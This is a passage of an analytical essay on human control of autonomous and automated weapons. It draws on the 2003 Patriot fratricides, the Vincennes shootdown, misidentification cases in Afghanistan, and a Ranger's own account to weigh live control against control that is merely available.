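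The battery could fire only with its crew's approval, which they gave. They had about a minute to decide and, FlightGlobal reports, were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was flying. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had delayed, because its flight path was changing. Hesitation might therefore have saved the aircraft, even without better information.

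On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. After the first accident, the Army had kept Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. When the display showed an incoming ballistic missile, the operator brought the battery to a ready state, and it fired because it was in automatic mode. In Scharre's account, the operator either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment, and the missile on the display was a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. CNA, a US research organisation that analyses military operations, reports instead that the software had classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile (CNA, 2018). It adds that an early-warning aircraft had reported the fighter as friendly and that the operator had not examined the available information.

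On either account, a person activated the weapon by deciding to bring the battery to readiness, and the software then attacked. That person may not have realised that this amounted to an order to fire. Although the decision came only seconds before the launch, it was not a judgement about the target.

The official inquiries mostly criticised how the Army had divided the work between crews and computers. One Army investigation cited by Scharre found a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, believed that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years to focus on ballistic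 missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as concluding that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Better crews might not have prevented the malfunction. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces it to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that reforming the Army's culture would not have prevented it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points to the planning assumption that missile attacks would be heavy. Automatic operation made sense under those conditions, but the coalition soon controlled the air, which changed what was in the sky. The soldiers at the consoles were in no position to question the sensor readings.

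The two accidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Such accidents were rare relative to the 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Scharre argues that they stayed rare because operators could halt the system once it had gone wrong, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at aircraft with faulty transponders. An incident the day after the Tornado was lost gives this some support. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. But the ability to halt the system was an imperfect remedy, since the F/A-18 was shot down while the precautions adopted after the first accident were in force.

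### Approving what a computer has chosen

The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado looks like automation bias, and experiments suggest that other operators are prone to it too. Cummings tested people who supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight with the help of a computer. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. The study dates from 2006 and concerned missile allocation, so it does not show how large the effect would be with a current targeting system. Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

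Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, cites Cummings's experiment in support of a five-level scale of human control. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, no person is involved. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepts the first level and might accept the second if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate, but he rejects the other three.

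Sharkey's main reason is that people under pressure think fast, and fast thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter when he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. Sharkey cites the Patriot accidents as examples of what happens when operators have only a short time to veto an attack, but operators had actively approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. This suggests that requiring approval protects less than it appears to.

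The first level also requires a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Artillery lacks this, but it is reasonable to require it of a munition that searches for targets.

### The *Vincennes* in 1988

Teaching operators to be sceptical of computers is too simple a remedy, because operators do not always trust them too much, as the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later, the ship shot it down with missiles.

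The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis system's recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily, stayed within a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian code. The crew told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter and, in the last moments, that it was descending towards them.

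The first error began with a brief military signal. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the device that reads transponder codes pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what he already expects. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the altitude on his own console but did not check it. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.

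Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He held fire as the aircraft came well inside the 20 miles at which he had planned to engage. But the gunboats took most of his attention, the aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, and the large screens he relied on could not display altitude.

The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used its data alone. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal, while Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the issue. The US military was investigating its own crew, so its finding that nobody was culpable deserves some caution. The recordings are stronger evidence because they contradicted what the crew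 remembered.

In Kuwait, people accepted a computer's wrong classification, while on the *Vincennes* they overlooked correct data. More scepticism towards displays might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. Both crews expected an attack, believed they were defending themselves, had minutes at most, and saw symbols and numbers instead of the aircraft. The F-15E crew over Kosovo had even less time, but they could see a steeple and were in no danger from it.

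### What people misidentify

A clear picture helps only if the person watching interprets it correctly. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which soldiers aimed at civilians they had mistaken for fighters. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

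In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video reported children, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops deciding whether to attack. Despite the hours of observation, helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running away and realised that these might be women. There were 23 civilian casualties. A munition with more than one warhead that selected its targets by recognising vehicles would not have stopped for this reason.

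CNA concludes that discussions of autonomous weapons should focus less on who pulls the trigger and more on the whole targeting process. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It studied normal civilian life in an area and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission. CNA attributes this largely to soldiers having to make fewer decisions under immediate pressure.

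This is good evidence for using earlier judgement alongside later judgement. The soldiers in Afghanistan still decided whether to fire, so the results do not show what would have happened if nobody had made that decision. The figure of one half also does not show how often people prevent mistakes, because it counts the civilians whom soldiers wrongly attacked but not the people they looked at and left alone. The figure would be the same if soldiers had rejected 50 wrong targets for each one they attacked.

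CNA also cites a study which found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The result applied to one period and set of circumstances, and complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing partly explain it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an operator with a good camera and plenty of time will judge well.

### A Ranger's account

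*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay published by the Modern War Institute in October, gives a first-hand account of such a failure. In August 2009, Ramos's Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

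Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he concludes that a person must make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where situations are less ambiguous.

Ramos argues for human judgement from a case in which it failed, which is unusual, and this candour makes Ramos a credible witness to what such a decision is like. The case shows that a trained leader with several sources in agreement can still be wrong, and that someone can take responsibility for a mistake at once. A single case cannot show how often leaders get such decisions right, or whether a machine would have done worse. Ramos's claim that AI "computes; it does not judge" is a philosophical position that the episode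 neither supports nor undermines. The case also shows that a leader near the fighting may still not see the target. Ramos relied on other people's reports, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did.

### Speed, numbers and jamming

Supporters of autonomous weapons object that human control takes time. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that the side that finds and strikes targets faster has a significant advantage and may end the war sooner. He also expects automatic recognition to reduce misidentification, for much the same reasons as Heller. The accidents above make this plausible, but Deptula gives no measurements of how often the software errs.

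The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles and rockets, which may leave only seconds to respond. Even there, armies have sometimes kept a person involved. The US C-RAM system tracks rockets and mortar rounds heading for a base, aims at them, and marks out sectors around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. In the version Scharre describes, an operator still has to confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A person can check those two things faster than they could judge whether a tank is worth destroying beside a clinic, though there is a risk that they will approve by reflex.

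An operator also rarely has to decide in seconds. The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews believed that something was about to hit them, but an operator supervising a munition that circles over a district is not under that pressure. The munition could keep a vehicle in view while the operator looked at it. Deptula himself notes that uncrewed aircraft can spend a long time over a target to make sure. Some targets would escape during the wait, which is a real military disadvantage, but a commander can weigh that against the risk of a wrong strike.

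Supervising many weapons at once is a harder problem. Suppose one operator supervises 20 munitions, each of which finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator must then make 120 decisions an hour, with an average of 30 seconds for each and less when several targets arrive together. The operator could easily end up approving everything. An army can assign fewer munitions to each operator or have the munitions circle until the operator is free. Either choice limits how many it can use at once, and being able to use many at once is much of their appeal.

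Jamming can cut the operator's link to the weapon. In Ukraine, it has led both sides to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot picks out a vehicle on the video and locks on to it, and software steers the drone if the signal fails during the final approach. Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has judged that attack, but once the signal fails, can no longer do what the F-15E crew did with three seconds to spare.

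A drone like the Russian V2U goes much further, since it can reportedly search for targets without a link to an operator. Jamming explains both designs, but an army that needs the less autonomous one may not need the other. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fibre limits range and can break, but it lets the pilot watch the target until impact.

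Another answer to jamming is to make a munition abandon its search when it loses the link, though it could still finish an attack on a vehicle that an operator had already approved. An enemy could then defeat the munition just by jamming it, so a commander who expects jamming everywhere would have little use for it. That commander would have to choose between a weapon that often fails to attack and one that attacks without anyone's judgement.

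### Live control and available control

Human control during operations can be live, meaning that a person looks at each target and decides whether to attack it, or available, meaning that a person could intervene but may not be watching. Which kind is needed depends on what the person would have to notice.

| Weapon and use | What may be wrong or change after launch | Control that would help |
|---|---|---|
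| Missile fired at a headquarters that analysts have studied, with a short flight | Very little | Little beyond the decision to fire |
| Gun that shoots down rockets over empty sea | A fault may recur | Available: someone who can switch it off |
| Air-defence missile where friendly or civilian aircraft fly | The aircraft's identity | Live, with information from outside the weapon's own sensors |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle a pilot has chosen | Someone may arrive in the last seconds | Live until impact in a town, less important in open country |
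| Munition that searches an inhabited district | The vehicle's identity, the people near it and the value of destroying it | Live, for each target |

Control that is merely available, such as an abort button, is enough to stop a fault from recurring, because the first wrong strike can alert someone. It is much less useful for preventing that first strike. An operator will not abort to protect the people beside a tank unless something draws attention to them, and the munition's software may not flag them. In a search over an inhabited district, an abort button alone would therefore leave most strikes as unjudged as if the munition were out of contact. The operator has to examine each target before the munition attacks, with enough time and information to refuse.

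Live control does not guarantee good judgement. The crew of the USS Vincennes had it in 1988 when they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down. But live control lets an operator judge the particular strike, which the commander could not do at launch. If the link fails before the operator has seen a target, the operator can no longer make that judgement, and a force that was relying on it has to ensure the munition stops searching.
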